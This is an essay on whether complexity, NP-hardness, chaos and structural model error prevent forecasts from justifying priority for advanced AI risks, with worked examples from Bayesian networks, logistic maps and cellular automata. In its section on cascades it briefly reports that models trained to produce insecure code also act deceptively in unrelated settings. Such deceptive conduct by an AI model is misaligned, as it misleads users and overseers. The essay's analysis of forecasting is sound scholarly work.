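# Forecasting under complexity: can uncertain pathways justify prioritising advanced AI risks?

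## The argument from complexity and the terms it uses

A government must divide a fixed disaster-protection budget between pandemics, floods and advanced AI. It has decades of rainfall and river records for floods and a long list of past outbreaks for pandemics, but nothing comparable for advanced AI. Advanced AI here means systems at or beyond human level across most cognitive work, including systems that do not yet exist. The people who worry about them most have existential risk in mind, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Some of them want AI to be the top priority.

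One answer to them leaves aside how dangerous the technology is and goes after the forecasting. AI and the society around it, on this view, are too complex for anyone to foresee where they are heading, so no forecast can give the government a reason to put AI first. Premise by premise:

1. AI development and the society it enters form a complex system.
2. Nobody can accurately forecast the course of such a system far ahead.
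3. Ranking a threat above others requires an accurate forecast of that threat.
4. So forecasts cannot justify ranking advanced AI risks above others.

The conclusion is about justification. Someone can accept it and still believe that advanced AI will probably end in disaster, but they cannot claim that a forecast entitles the government to spend on that belief ahead of other threats. The conclusion also applies to a budget with nothing in it for AI. Such a budget ranks AI last, and if forecasts cannot justify one ranking, they cannot justify the reverse. The conclusion does not affect other kinds of reasons, such as a treaty obligation or harm that has already happened.

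Different writers supply different parts of the argument. The forum post *longtermism and computational complexity* uses the theory of computation to defend a version of premise 2, but accepts costly measures against climate change and nuclear war. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to the lack of evidence behind the probability estimates. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue in detail for premise 1 in their review article, *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance*. They also accept much of premise 2, writing that neither technologists nor policymakers can reliably predict what AI systems will be able to do. Yet they conclude that regulators should be ready to act early on incomplete information, which conflicts with at least the spirit of premise 3.

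### The terms

A good part of the disagreement comes from a few words that people use loosely.

- A *forecast* is a claim about a future event or about its probability. Example: "There is a 30% chance that the river will top its banks on Thursday."
- A *coarse forecast* gives a broad class of outcomes, a range or a direction, without the detailed course of events. Example: "This valley will flood at least once in the next thirty years."
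- A *measured trend* is a quantity that someone records repeatedly over time. Example: training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training an AI model.
- A *pathway* is a causal sequence of steps from present AI systems to a specified outcome. Example: utilities hand their control rooms to copies of one AI model, a defect shows up in all the copies together, and several countries lose power and water.
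- *Deep uncertainty* is the condition in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. Example: two advisers with the same data disagree about whether people could lose control of an AI system at all, and have no common model with which to settle it.
- *Threat prioritisation* means giving one threat more money, attention or legal force than others that compete for the same resources. Example: moving £100 million from flood walls to the safety testing of AI models.

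The argument is weak in the step from premise 2, which is about the course of a system, to premise 3, which is about a threat. A hydrologist can recommend a flood wall without knowing on which day in 2041 the river will overflow, because a coarse forecast is enough. If the same holds for AI, premise 2 could be true of the detailed course of events while ranking threats might need only a coarser forecast, and the conclusion would not follow. "Far ahead" is also vague. Premise 2 does not apply to a danger close enough for forecasts still to work, but how close that is remains unspecified.

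### Is AI a complex system?

Kolt and colleagues use Simon's informal definition of a complex system from *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Such a system has many parts that interact in a non-simple way, so that even someone who knows every part and every rule of their interaction will find it "not a trivial matter" to work out how the whole behaves. For example, a biologist may know how each ant in a colony reacts to its neighbours and still struggle to predict what the colony will do.

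"Not trivial" is much weaker than "impossible". Simon added that the whole exceeds its parts in a pragmatic sense, not a metaphysical one, and much of his paper explains why scientists cope. He argued that complex systems are often hierarchies of subsystems within subsystems, and that a researcher can treat something enormously complicated inside as a single unit. Astronomers do this with stars and some biologists with cells, and if they are careful they "usually get away with it". So premise 2 does not follow from the definition. When Kolt and colleagues write that complex systems "entail inherent unpredictability", they go beyond the passage from Simon that they quote.

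The definition creates another problem for the critic because it also covers the other two items in the budget, floods and pandemics. Kolt and colleagues count cities, social networks and financial markets among complex systems, and they draw on climate policy and public health as fields that already deal with complexity. River basins and epidemics also fit the definition. If complexity by itself ruled out ranking risks, the government could not rank floods or pandemics either, and few critics of AI forecasting want to claim that. The critic therefore has to show that AI is different, either in how the system behaves or in how much anyone knows about it.

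In the preprint *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025), Kolt and colleagues attribute five properties to AI systems, their training and the settings where people use them: nonlinear growth, unpredictable scaling and emergence, feedback loops, cascading effects, and a susceptibility to catastrophic failures. They call the last of these "tail risks", meaning rare events with very large losses. The evidence is stronger for some of these properties than for others.

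Growth is the best documented but gives premise 2 the least support. Training compute grew by a factor of four to five each year between 2010 and 2024, and the datasets for training language models have recently grown by a factor of three a year. This growth is nonlinear, but nonlinear growth can be predictable, as compound interest is. If a forecaster does not know whether the yearly factor for compute is four or five, the estimate after ten years of unbroken growth ranges from roughly one million to ten million times the starting amount. That gap matters for ordering chips, but compute will have grown enormously either way. The real doubt is whether the growth will last, which is a separate question from whether it is nonlinear.

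AI most resembles other complex systems in emergence, the appearance of properties in the whole that nobody could infer from the parts. Cross-entropy loss, the main measure of how a model is doing in training, falls predictably along a power law as developers add parameters, data and compute, so each tenfold increase cuts it by about the same fraction. The model's abilities are much harder to predict. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was larger than earlier models but similar in structure, and it could pick up a new task from a few demonstrations. In late 2024 OpenAI's o3 solved over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics on which earlier models had reached 2%. The mathematician Terence Tao had expected the problems to "resist AIs for several years at least".

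These surprises are documented, but the comparison with physics that often accompanies them is an analogy. Kolt and colleagues present it as one, writing that sudden new abilities "can be analogized" to phase transitions, such as water freezing. Others are less cautious. In *Complex systems science in the AI era*, a published discussion among complexity researchers, one participant, Zhang, presents the jump in abilities past a certain number of parameters as a case of the phase transitions common in complex systems. Simon began his paper by warning that analogies can mislead, depending on whether the similarity is significant or superficial. Here the similarity is a little odd, because water freezes at a known temperature. If new AI abilities arrived in the same way, and someone had found the law governing them, they would be easier to forecast than they are now.

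Feedback loops exist in systems already in use. Algorithms that predict house prices influence what people pay, and those prices then feed the next round of predictions. This is an example of performative prediction, in which a forecast changes the thing it forecasts. Recommender systems strengthen the tastes they respond to. People whom developers pay to label training data have passed the work on to AI models. Training a model on the output of other models can degrade it in some circumstances, although, according to a footnote in the preprint, such data were central to the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The loops most closely connected to catastrophe are those in which AI models check the safety of other AI models or help with safety research. Kolt and colleagues say only that these loops "could also arise" and that forecasting their precise shape will likely be impossible.

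The documented cases of cascades come mostly from outside AI, as when a power cut takes down the internet and the loss of the internet causes further power cuts. Kolt and colleagues write that similar dynamics "could—and perhaps already do—arise" in AI, but their evidence is of failures that occur together. Many products run on the same foundation model (a general-purpose model that developers adapt to many uses), so one defect can turn up in all of them. Models that produce insecure code also tend to give malicious advice and act deceptively in settings unrelated to code. Such shared weaknesses make a cascade more likely but do not amount to one. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's systemic environmental risks, describes a hypothetical cascade in which a failure spreads through a food system that relies on AI for irrigation, pest control and logistics.

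The claim that AI systems could fail catastrophically rests entirely on inference. Kolt and colleagues argue that financial markets, with their interlocking feedback loops, occasionally produce huge and unforeseen crashes, and that AI systems share the relevant features and so could create similar risks. Their example, a malfunctioning AI system that discharges untreated effluent from a wastewater plant, is hypothetical and far less severe than extinction.

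Premise 1 covers society as well as the machines, and the literature on society is more conceptual. According to *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025), companies under regulation learn and reorganise, which often moves the risk elsewhere instead of reducing it, and a small change in the rules can matter more than a large one. *Artificial intelligence, complexity, and systemic resilience in global governance* attributes information bubbles and upheavals in labour markets to interactions among many algorithms and actors, with no single one responsible. Both accounts are plausible, but neither passage offers a measurement. Some experimental evidence exists on a smaller scale. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) cites a study in which AI agents, with no people among them, formed rival echo chambers, and other work in which populations of language models spontaneously developed social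 conventions.

AI and its surroundings count as complex in Simon's sense even without any of this. They only need to have many parts that interact in non-simple ways, and nobody seriously denies that they do. Premise 1 is therefore easy to grant, and the argument depends mostly on premise 2.

### Three grounds for doubting prediction

People who say that complex systems cannot be predicted may mean that the calculation is too long, that small errors grow too fast, or that there is nothing to base a probability on. Simple cases that each involve only one of these problems help to distinguish them.

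A problem is computationally intractable when large cases take an unmanageable amount of time to solve, even if all the information is available and nothing is random. One example is checking whether any group of numbers in a list of positive and negative whole numbers adds up to exactly zero. This takes a minute for a short list, but no one knows a general method whose running time stays manageable for long lists. *Longtermism and computational complexity* argues that, for this reason, even someone with a complete probabilistic theory of the world might have no efficient way to work out whether a given catastrophe has any chance of happening.

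A double pendulum, one rod hinged to the end of another, has short, well-known equations that a laptop can run in a moment. But two pendulums released from almost the same position soon swing in completely different ways, a behaviour known as chaos. *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) credits Edward Lorenz's 1963 work with explaining how a system that follows fixed laws can still depend so sensitively on its starting point. Structural model error, which is error in the form of the equations rather than in the inputs, can also make a forecast wrong, and measuring the starting point perfectly would not fix it.

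Estimating the probability that a bent coin lands heads takes hardly any computation, but if nobody has ever tossed the coin, a person who says 50% and a person who says 70% have equally little to go on. They lack evidence, which could be either a record of tosses or a theory of bent coins. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of extinction from AI lack evidence in the same way.

A remedy for one of these problems may be useless for another. A faster algorithm would help with the list of numbers but not with the coin. A hundred tosses would help a lot with the coin but not with the pendulum. A forecaster who can't predict the pendulum's exact position can still describe its general pattern of motion, but the question of whether some numbers sum to zero has no such approximate answer. Likewise, in the debate about AI, one commenter on the forum post objected that forecasters never attempt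 the intractable calculation, since they work with simpler models that they can run. That is a serious objection to the post, but it doesn't answer the charge that the simpler models have no data behind them.

Pilditch (2024), in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, draws part of this distinction by naming deep uncertainty and combinatorial explosion as two fundamental difficulties of reasoning about the future. In a combinatorial explosion, the possible decisions, sources of information and explanatory models multiply until no one can check them all. Pilditch writes about language models as advisers to governments and companies. He thinks both difficulties limit how well any reasoner, human or machine, can do, although AI tools might eventually do better than people.

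Attacking premise 3 is more promising than replying to any single ground, because a coarse forecast is often possible even when a system is chaotic or an exact calculation would take too long to finish. It is less clear that a coarse forecast is possible without evidence, since someone with no past cases and no theory may have as little basis for forecasting a broad class of outcomes as for forecasting a detailed one.

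## Computational intractability: can long-term risks be computed at all?

The philosopher David Kinney gives the most technical defence of premise 2 in *longtermism and computational complexity*, posted on 31 August 2022. The post appears among the entries to the Effective Altruism Forum's *Criticism and Red Teaming Contest* (2022), which invited critical work on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and time. Kinney criticises longtermism, a view common in that movement, which holds that protecting the far future is among the most important things people can do now. He agrees that future people matter, but worries that finite creatures may be unable to work out which long-term risks to act on.

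### The argument

In plain words, Kinney's premises are these:

1. If a harmful event might occur, there is some size of harm at which people ought to take costly steps against it now.
2. If an event will not occur, no size of harm gives them a reason to take such steps.
3. There may be no efficient method that takes any theory of how events depend on one another, together with any harmful event, and works out whether the theory allows that event to occur.

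So there may be no efficient method for deciding whether to act that works across all theories and all events. Kinney assumes that a principle can guide action in general only if people can efficiently work out what it recommends in any given case, and he concludes that longtermism may fail to guide action.

Kinney illustrates the second premise with a collision between Venus and the Earth tomorrow. It would be terrible, but Venus will not leave its orbit, so nobody should pay to prevent it. The first premise is more contentious. Under it, a bad enough event calls for costly action at any probability above zero, which gives enormous weight to the difference between a tiny probability and zero. Philosophers call this attitude fanaticism, and Kinney is willing to accept it if people could live by it. One reader replied that most longtermists would reject the premise as Kinney words it, because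 it ignores how much the steps cost and how much they would help. A government with a fixed budget would have to reject it too.

### What NP-hard means

The third premise rests on computational complexity theory, which studies how the time needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. If the time grows with the square of the size, doubling the size quadruples the time. Computer scientists call a method efficient if its time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size, and they call the class of yes-or-no problems with such a method P. But if each extra item doubles the time, a computer that needs one second for 30 items needs about 17 minutes for 40 and about 12 days for 50.

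The class NP contains the problems for which someone can check a "yes" answer efficiently, given the right hint. Deciding whether some of the numbers in a list sum to zero is one example, because anyone who is shown the right numbers can add them up. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for solving it would yield an efficient method for every problem in NP. Most specialists believe that no efficient method exists for NP-hard problems, but nobody has proved it. Kinney's conclusion is therefore conditional on that belief being correct. He admits, with some humour, that his only evidence for it is expert opinion, which he has just told his readers to distrust.

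### Bayesian networks and 100 variables

Kinney represents a theory as a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with no loops, plus a small table of probabilities for each variable. The arrows run into a variable from its "parents", the variables it directly depends on. For example, "the valley floods" might have the parents "heavy rain" and "the dam fails", and its table would give the probability of a flood for each of the four combinations of the parents being true or false.

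The diagram can greatly reduce the number of probabilities needed. A complete table for 100 yes-or-no variables needs one probability for every combination of answers, which makes 2^100, or about 1.27 × 10^30, entries. A computer that added up a billion billion entries a second would take about 40,000 years to add them all. If the variables form a chain, with each depending only on the one before, 199 numbers describe the whole system, because the first variable needs one number and each of the other 99 needs two (its probability if the previous answer was yes, and if it was no).

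The number of possible futures is a poor guide to how hard a forecast is to compute. Suppose we want the probability that a reservoir is above its danger mark on each of 100 days. If it was above the mark yesterday, the probability that it is above today is 80%, and otherwise it is 5%. Starting from a safe first day, the probability is 5% on day two, 0.80 × 5% + 0.05 × 95% = 8.75% on day three, and about 20% by day 100. This takes 99 short sums, without listing the 1.27 × 10^30 possible histories.

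A short description does not guarantee an easy calculation, however. Cooper proved in 1990 that working out whether a chosen variable in a Bayesian network has any probability above zero is NP-hard. His proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Take three statements, A, B and C, and three conditions:

- A or B or C is true.
- A is false, or B is false, or C is true.
- A is true, or B is false, or C is false.

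A fair coin flip sets each statement to true or false, and a final variable, "catastrophe", is true if all three conditions hold and false otherwise. Five of the eight combinations satisfy the conditions, so the probability of catastrophe is 5/8. With 300 statements and a thousand conditions, the network is still easy to write down, but determining whether catastrophe is possible requires finding out whether any combination satisfies every condition. No known method does this efficiently for all such puzzles.

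The reservoir and the puzzle differ in how interconnected their variables are. In a chain, the calculation carries only one variable forward at a time. In a heavily interconnected network, it may have to track many together, and each extra one doubles the work. If a 100-variable network never requires tracking more than ten at once, the calculation takes roughly 100,000 steps, which is trivial for a computer.

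### Would an approximate answer do?

Kinney anticipates the reply that nobody needs to distinguish a probability of zero from one that is almost zero. A decision-maker could cap the harm of any catastrophe, set a minimum cost of acting, and ask only whether the probability exceeds some threshold, say 1%. He answers that this problem is NP-hard too. His proof, which draws on a 1994 result by Shimony, doesn't seem to work, because it relies on a condition that is met if either of two alternatives is true, and one of them always is. But the claim is correct, as a small change to the puzzle network shows. If the catastrophe happens either when all the conditions hold or when a separate accident with a 1% probability occurs, its probability exceeds 1% exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

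With 300 statements, though, the probability may exceed 1% by less than 10^-90, and the threshold problem is hard because it requires an exact answer even then. No budget decision depends on a difference that small. To tell whether the probability is below 1% or above 2%, a computer can simulate the network 10,000 times, from causes to effects, and count the catastrophes. It will find about 100 or fewer in the first case and about 200 or more in the second, and chance will usually move those counts by only ten or fifteen.

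Kinney accepts that simulation of this kind is efficient, citing Dagum and Luby (1993). His best technical point is that forecasters also want to update on what they observe, and Dagum and Luby proved in the same paper that approximating a probability *given* some observations is NP-hard in general. The simplest method, for example, is to run the simulation many times and discard every run that disagrees with the observations. This is practical if one run in ten agrees, but hopeless if only one in 10^30 does, which can easily happen with a long list of detailed observations.

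This result also covers all networks, including the most awkward. In 1997 Dagum and Luby gave an efficient method that, as Kinney describes it, works if no combination of events has a probability of exactly zero or one. Kinney objects that longtermists would first have to accept limits on harms and costs, since otherwise they would have to devote resources to every conceivable catastrophe. That is a problem for fanatics, but the assumption is mild for anyone else. It also makes Kinney's original question moot, because every event then has some chance of happening.

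His last point concerns precision. Canetti and colleagues showed that the computation needed for sampling grows with the square of the accuracy. If an estimate within five percentage points takes a minute, one within 2.5 points takes four minutes and one within a hundredth of a point takes about 174 days. The arithmetic is right, but the runs are independent, so 1,000 computers working in parallel could finish in a little over four hours. Estimating very small probabilities by plain sampling takes a lot of computation, but it is far from impossible.

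### From the general problem to a particular forecast

If P ≠ NP, as is widely conjectured, an NP-hardness result implies that no efficient method solves every problem in a family, though a particular problem in that family may still be easy. *Complexity no Bar to AI* makes a related objection to arguments that AI systems must remain weak because of complexity theory. It argues that they overlook constant factors, extra resources and the large returns that a small advantage in intelligence can bring.

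Kinney concedes that special methods are efficient where a variable sits in a sparse part of the network, with few arrows around it. He doubts that catastrophes are always found there, since an event's position in the network can't be inferred from how bad it is. A reader objected that intelligent agents steer away from bad outcomes, which would link the two. Even setting that objection aside, Kinney's premise also implies that catastrophes have no special tendency to sit in the parts where computation is hard.

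The same reader suggested that many belief networks are sparse and that a forecaster could fill one in with subjective probabilities. Kinney agreed that someone can design a sparse network with a variable for an AI catastrophe, but he doubted that it would justify the resulting probability well enough for a costly bet. He thought intelligence and the interactions of intelligent creatures needed far more careful modelling. He may well be right, but his objection is to the evidence for the model, since the computation on such a network would be very quick.

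He had a better answer to the objection that forecasters never use intractable models. He wrote that when people call an event possible, their claim may conflict with their other beliefs, if someone spelled all of those beliefs out. Checking a person's entire set of beliefs for consistency could be intractable, but the same problem affects every belief, including the belief that AI is harmless.

### The election exchange

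One reader argued that Kinney had confused narrow events with broad classes of events. An election has infinitely many possible outcomes if each is described in full detail, down to the exact spot where a candidate is standing at ten in the evening. Forecasters group these outcomes into "A wins" and "B wins" and give each group a probability. The reader compared this to picking a random point on a circle, where any exact point has probability zero but the right half has probability 0.5. Possible worlds in 2100 can likewise be grouped by whether AI has caused human extinction, and the reader thought it absurd to give either group a probability of zero.

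Kinney replied with the example of an infinite series of fair coin tosses. The possible series divide cleanly into those with finitely many heads and those with infinitely many, but the first class has probability zero and the second has probability one. He wrote that elections are different because people understand how they work. A forecaster can estimate turnout and how the votes will split, then add up the cases in which each candidate wins. He saw no comparable understanding of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full breadth of human abilities.

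The reader is right that forecasting a broad class of futures does not require forecasting each detailed future in it, as the reservoir example also shows, so the sheer number of futures is not an obstacle. Kinney is right that defining a class does not establish how probable it is. His coin example is slightly awkward, though, because grouping works in it and gives exact probabilities of zero and one, which follow from a known model of fair, independent tosses. The example shows that not every class should be assigned a positive probability, but it gives no reason to assign zero to extinction from AI.

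The reader then conceded that people understand AI much less well than elections, but maintained that they know enough to assign positive and "likely substantial" probabilities. For threat prioritisation, "substantial" matters much more than "positive", because a probability of one in a trillion is positive but would not justify moving any money from flood walls to AI safety. Neither of them argued for a particular probability in the exchange, and by this stage they were no longer disagreeing about computation.

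### Does the argument prove too much?

The difficulty described by Cooper's theorem depends on the size and shape of the network, not on how far ahead it looks, so a theory of next winter's influenza can be as hard to compute with as a theory of the year 3000. If the hardness of the general problem were enough to stop a principle from guiding action, it would rule out pandemic planning too. Several readers noticed this. One asked why the argument applied only to longtermists, since it would be just as intractable to say whether a charity's near-term project could achieve its aim. Kinney recommends returning to helping people in danger now, like a child drowning in a pond, but another reader pointed out that the full consequences of saving the child are just as hard to compute, a version of the problem that philosophers call cluelessness.

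Kinney makes an exception for climate change. He writes that data support a fairly narrow set of climate models, from which people can efficiently infer that a catastrophe has a positive probability. He treats nuclear war similarly, since the weapons exist and their effects are on record. These exceptions are reasonable, but they defeat his general argument. If inference over every possible theory must be efficient, the case for climate policy fails along with the case for AI policy. If inference only needs to be efficient on the models that the evidence supports, then NP-hardness rules out neither, and the dispute is about whether the evidence supports any model of catastrophe from advanced AI.

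A later essay, *Everybody Wants to Rule the Future*, tries to strengthen the case for intractability by granting longtermists perfect probabilities. They must still choose between two interventions, each followed by a long series of decisions made with incomplete information. Madani and colleagues proved that, for plans with no end date, no algorithm can always determine whether some strategy achieves more than a given value. This is worse than NP-hard, since even unlimited time would not help. The essay extends the result to comparisons by constructing a choice between entering an uncertain world and taking a safe option worth exactly that value. An algorithm that always picked the better option would also solve the problem Madani and colleagues proved unsolvable.

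The proof requires an infinite time horizon. If there is a fixed end date, or if future benefits are discounted at a constant rate, an algorithm can compute each option's value to any desired precision, although this may take impractically long. It may then fail only to rank options whose values are nearly equal. A commenter suggested that many longtermists picture a short period of danger followed by stability, which looks like a problem with an end date. The essay's author replied that a period of danger from AI would end only when someone had made AI safe, and that when this happens depends on the decisions being evaluated. The author accepted that diverting a known asteroid is an easier kind of problem. The commenter also pointed out that the results seem to apply to nearly any realistic justification based on expected value, and asked what would work better. The author didn't know, but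 still thought malaria nets were a sensible idea.

When pressed, Kinney defended a more modest position. He argued that because it is generally difficult to infer that an unprecedented catastrophe is possible, there is good reason to demand a "demonstrably tractable model" before spending heavily. This standard is useful because it requires forecasters to show their working. But tractability is easy to achieve, since even a model that multiplies three guesses together is tractable. Kinney wants a model that the data support, and his theorems do not specify how much support is enough.

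Intractability does not favour doing nothing either. A reader asked why someone who cannot tell whether a probability is zero should treat it as zero. Kinney answered that combining the zero and positive possibilities gives a positive number, which might contradict the person's other commitments. He also worried that always choosing a positive number would direct more and more resources to increasingly unlikely catastrophes. Both concerns are fair, but choosing zero could contradict those commitments just as easily. Kinney acknowledged in the thread that he had no worked-out theory of how people should reason when they cannot complete the calculation.

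## Chaos, model error and coarse prediction

Chaos is a more familiar reason than intractability for accepting premise 2. But the broad behaviour of a chaotic system, such as the double pendulum, can be easy to forecast even when forecasting its details is hopeless.

### A rule that doubles errors

Biologists use rules called logistic maps as rough models of animal populations. One such rule repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). For example, x could be the number of fish in a pond as a fraction of the most the pond can hold, with one step for each week. If the pond starts 30% full, the rule gives 84% after a week, then 54%, 99% and 2%, as overcrowding leads to a crash.

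We can see why errors grow by writing x as sin²θ, where θ is an angle between 0° and 90°. Then 4x(1 − x) equals sin²(2θ), so each step doubles the angle and any error in it. (An angle past 90° folds back, so 100° counts as 80°.) The error in x also doubles on average, though it grows faster in some weeks than in others. At that average rate, an initial error of 10^-10, or one part in ten billion, reaches about 0.86 after 33 weeks. Since x can only range from 0 to 1, the forecast for week 33 is little better than a guess. Better measurement doesn't help much, because making the initial error ten billion times smaller would only extend the limit from 33 weeks to 66.

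The same trigonometry gives a reliable long-run forecast. From almost any starting point, the angle spends equal time in equal ranges over a long run. The pond is more than 90% full when the angle is between 71.6° and 90°, which is 20.5% of the full range. So over a long run, the pond will be more than 90% full in about 20.5% of weeks. Its owner can rely on that figure even without knowing whether the pond will be that full in week 40.

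Forecasters can also estimate probabilities for the period between the first few weeks and the long run. They run the rule from many starting points that all fit their measurements and count how many end up in each range. Weather services do this too, and call the set of runs an ensemble. The probabilities become vaguer with time but remain trustworthy, provided the rule itself is right.

### A slightly wrong equation

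The rule a forecasting model uses is usually slightly wrong. In *Laplace’s Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) argue that this structural model error is a worse problem than chaos. They claim that even the slightest such error compromises the probabilities produced by a nonlinear model, meaning one whose output does not change in proportion to its input. If they are right, forecasters cannot avoid the problem by giving probabilities instead of exact forecasts.

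In their thought experiment, a demon knows everything about the pond. His Senior Apprentice knows the true rule but can only measure the starting point roughly. The Freshman Apprentice also has a rough measurement, and he uses a slightly wrong rule, 4x(1 − x). The true rule is 0.9 × 4x(1 − x) + 0.32 × x(1 − 2x² + x³). The two formulas look very different, but from the same starting point their results after one week never differ by more than 0.005.

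Frigg and colleagues ran both rules on a computer from the same 1,024 starting points, clustered around the true one, and divided the possible results into 32 ranges. After two and four weeks, the apprentices' probabilities were fairly similar, but after eight they hardly overlapped. The Freshman thought the actual result very unlikely and expected the pond to be in a different state. To check that this was not bad luck, Frigg and colleagues repeated the exercise with 2,048 different clusters. At eight weeks, the apprentices agreed in only about a quarter of cases, and in almost half they disagreed about as badly as in the first.

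The Freshman then opens a casino that takes bets on the pond four weeks ahead, a range at which his probabilities still look good. The gamblers know nothing that he doesn't and follow crude rules, such as always betting a tenth of their money on events he gives a probability between 1/16 and 1/8. In the simulations, most casinos with £1 million in capital went bust within a few rounds, and the last failed after 40. Small errors in his probabilities were enough to ruin the casinos because the gamblers could keep betting on events he had judged too unlikely.

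As a tentative remedy, Frigg and colleagues had the Freshman set his odds as if every event had at least a 20% chance, so that no bet paid more than five times the stake. The gamblers stopped winning. These odds no longer correspond to probabilities, because an event with a 95% chance and its opposite now count as 95% and 20%, which add up to more than 100%. Frigg and colleagues leave open how to make decisions with such numbers. Still, their remedy is a sensible warning against trusting very low probabilities from a model whose form nobody has checked.

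Coarse forecasts, such as the long-run share of weeks in which the pond is nearly full, can also be badly wrong when the model is slightly wrong. In the simulations, the apprentices' probabilities became similar again by weeks 16 and 32 and approached the long-run pattern of the Freshman's rule. But Frigg and colleagues warn that this need not happen with other models, and a small change to the pond shows why. If the coefficient is 3.83 instead of 4, the pond settles from almost any starting point into a three-week cycle, at about 16%, 50% and 96% full. It is then more than 90% full in one week out of three, instead of 20.5% of weeks. Average fullness changes much less, from 50% to 54%, so some coarse quantities are less sensitive to model error than others.

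This change is larger than the Freshman's mistake, since the two rules can differ by up to 0.0425 after one week. Frigg and colleagues would also call it a parameter error, because the form of the equation stays the same. It still shows that the accuracy of a long-run average depends on the accuracy of the model used to calculate it.

### How common is the problem?

Erica Thompson named the problem the hawkmoth effect in 2013, by analogy with the butterfly effect (sensitivity to the starting point). Thompson and Smith's *Consequences of the Hawkmoth Effect* paraphrases it as the possibility of being arbitrarily close to the correct equations and still not close to the correct future. Everyone in the debate accepts that this can happen, but they disagree about how often it does and who bears the burden of proof.

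Frigg and colleagues appeal to structural stability. Roughly, a system is structurally stable if a small change in its equation changes its trajectories only a little. They cite mathematical results showing that many systems lack this property, and conclude that anyone forecasting with a nonlinear model must first argue that the model is stable. They admit it is plausible but not rigorously proved that these results lead to misleading probabilities.

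Goodwin and Winsberg (2016), in *Missing the Forest for the Fish*, reply that this argument relies on an analogy between a model of fish in an imaginary pond and models such as those used in climate science. They argue that differences between the two weaken the analogy for a great many climate projects. If they are right, the pond example may show what can go wrong without putting the burden of proof on every modeller.

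In *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017) challenge the mathematics. Their best point is that a system without structural stability only lacks a guarantee that nearby equations will give similar forecasts. A single nearby equation with a very different forecast is enough to remove that guarantee, even if every other nearby equation gives almost the same forecast. In the pond example, coefficients that produce a repeating cycle exist arbitrarily close to 4, so no margin around 4 guarantees chaos. But these coefficients become rarer closer to 4, and one picked at random very near 4 will almost certainly give chaos.

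They add that the theorems Frigg and colleagues cite cover only rules that can be run backwards. The pond's rule can't be run backwards, because 30% and 70% both lead to 84%.

They also think that "never more than 0.005 apart after one week" is a poor definition of a small error. They prove that a modeller can mix a little of any other rule into the original and keep the one-week difference as small as desired. With so many possible changes, some unsurprisingly lead to wild disagreement later. The experiment can't show how often a slightly wrong equation misleads, because its 2,048 trials varied the starting points but always used the same wrong equation. A related complaint, that the Freshman's error looks large when plotted well outside the range from 0 to 1, is weaker because the pond's values never leave that range.

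Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, reject these criticisms. They restate their position conditionally, saying that model error limits probability forecasts in principle if the model's dynamics are structurally unstable. This is easier to defend than the claim that the slightest error compromises any nonlinear model, but it leaves open how much damage the error will do in a given case.

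Evidence from practice supports neither extreme. Nabergall and colleagues report that, in climate modellers' experience, small changes to a model usually make little difference to its results. But they also accept that structural error is the main source of growing error in weather forecasts, and that better models are a large part of why those forecasts have improved. Seven to ten days before Hurricane Sandy struck in 2012, the European weather model accurately placed its landfall in the New York area, while the American model predicted it would head out to sea. The difference between the models mattered more than uncertainty about the starting conditions. Some errors come from a missing process. An atmospheric model without the chemistry on polar clouds that causes the ozone hole would not have produced the hole from any starting conditions.

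Nabergall and colleagues conclude that people have to judge models case by case, in light of the evidence and the decision at hand. That seems right, but it is less reassuring for AI forecasters than it might sound, because nobody has an equation for the development of AI that is within 0.005 of the truth. Forecasters' models are far more likely to leave out something important, as the early ozone models did, than to contain only the microscopic errors that the two sides dispute.

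### Calculations without a shortcut

Some systems are hard to forecast even for someone who knows the rule and the starting point exactly. Stephen Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* if the only way to learn its later states is to run it step by step. The pond with a coefficient of 4 is reducible. Anyone who knows the starting angle can multiply it by 2^1000 to jump straight to week 1,000, although they would need to know that angle to hundreds of decimal places.

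Wolfram's standard examples are cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each black or white, in which a cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. A rule specifies a result for each of the eight possible colour patterns of three cells, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules. Under rule 30, a single black cell grows into a pattern that looks random. Nobody knows a general way to find the central cell's colour after a million steps without doing the work of running them.

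Computational irreducibility differs from NP-hardness. A million steps of rule 30 is a manageable calculation, but a forecaster can't complete it with much less work than the system itself does. If society were irreducible in this sense, a perfect simulation of it might be no faster than waiting to see what happens.

Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed in papers of 2004 and 2006 that the lack of a shortcut for a system's details may not prevent a coarse forecast. They grouped the cells of cellular automata into small blocks, gave each block a single colour, and looked for a rule that used only the blocks but gave the same result as running the original cells and grouping them afterwards. They found such rules for 240 of the 256 elementary automata. One of these was rule 110, which can carry out any computation that a computer can and has no general shortcut for its details. They conclude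 that irreducible processes can be predictable "at a coarse-grained level of description", a passage quoted in *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019).

Rule 146 shows how this can work. Under it, a cell becomes black if it and both its neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. Otherwise it becomes white. From a random start, the cells form an irregular pattern of triangles. If we divide the row into blocks of three and call a block "full" when all its cells are black, a block will be full three steps later exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks are full now. A forecaster can therefore predict perfectly which blocks will be full without knowing how the cells are arranged inside the blocks that aren't.

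The coarse forecast will also be almost useless. Unless the whole row starts black, full regions shrink from both ends until none is left. After that, the forecast is always "no block is full", even though individual cells keep changing, so it gives very little information about how many cells will be black.

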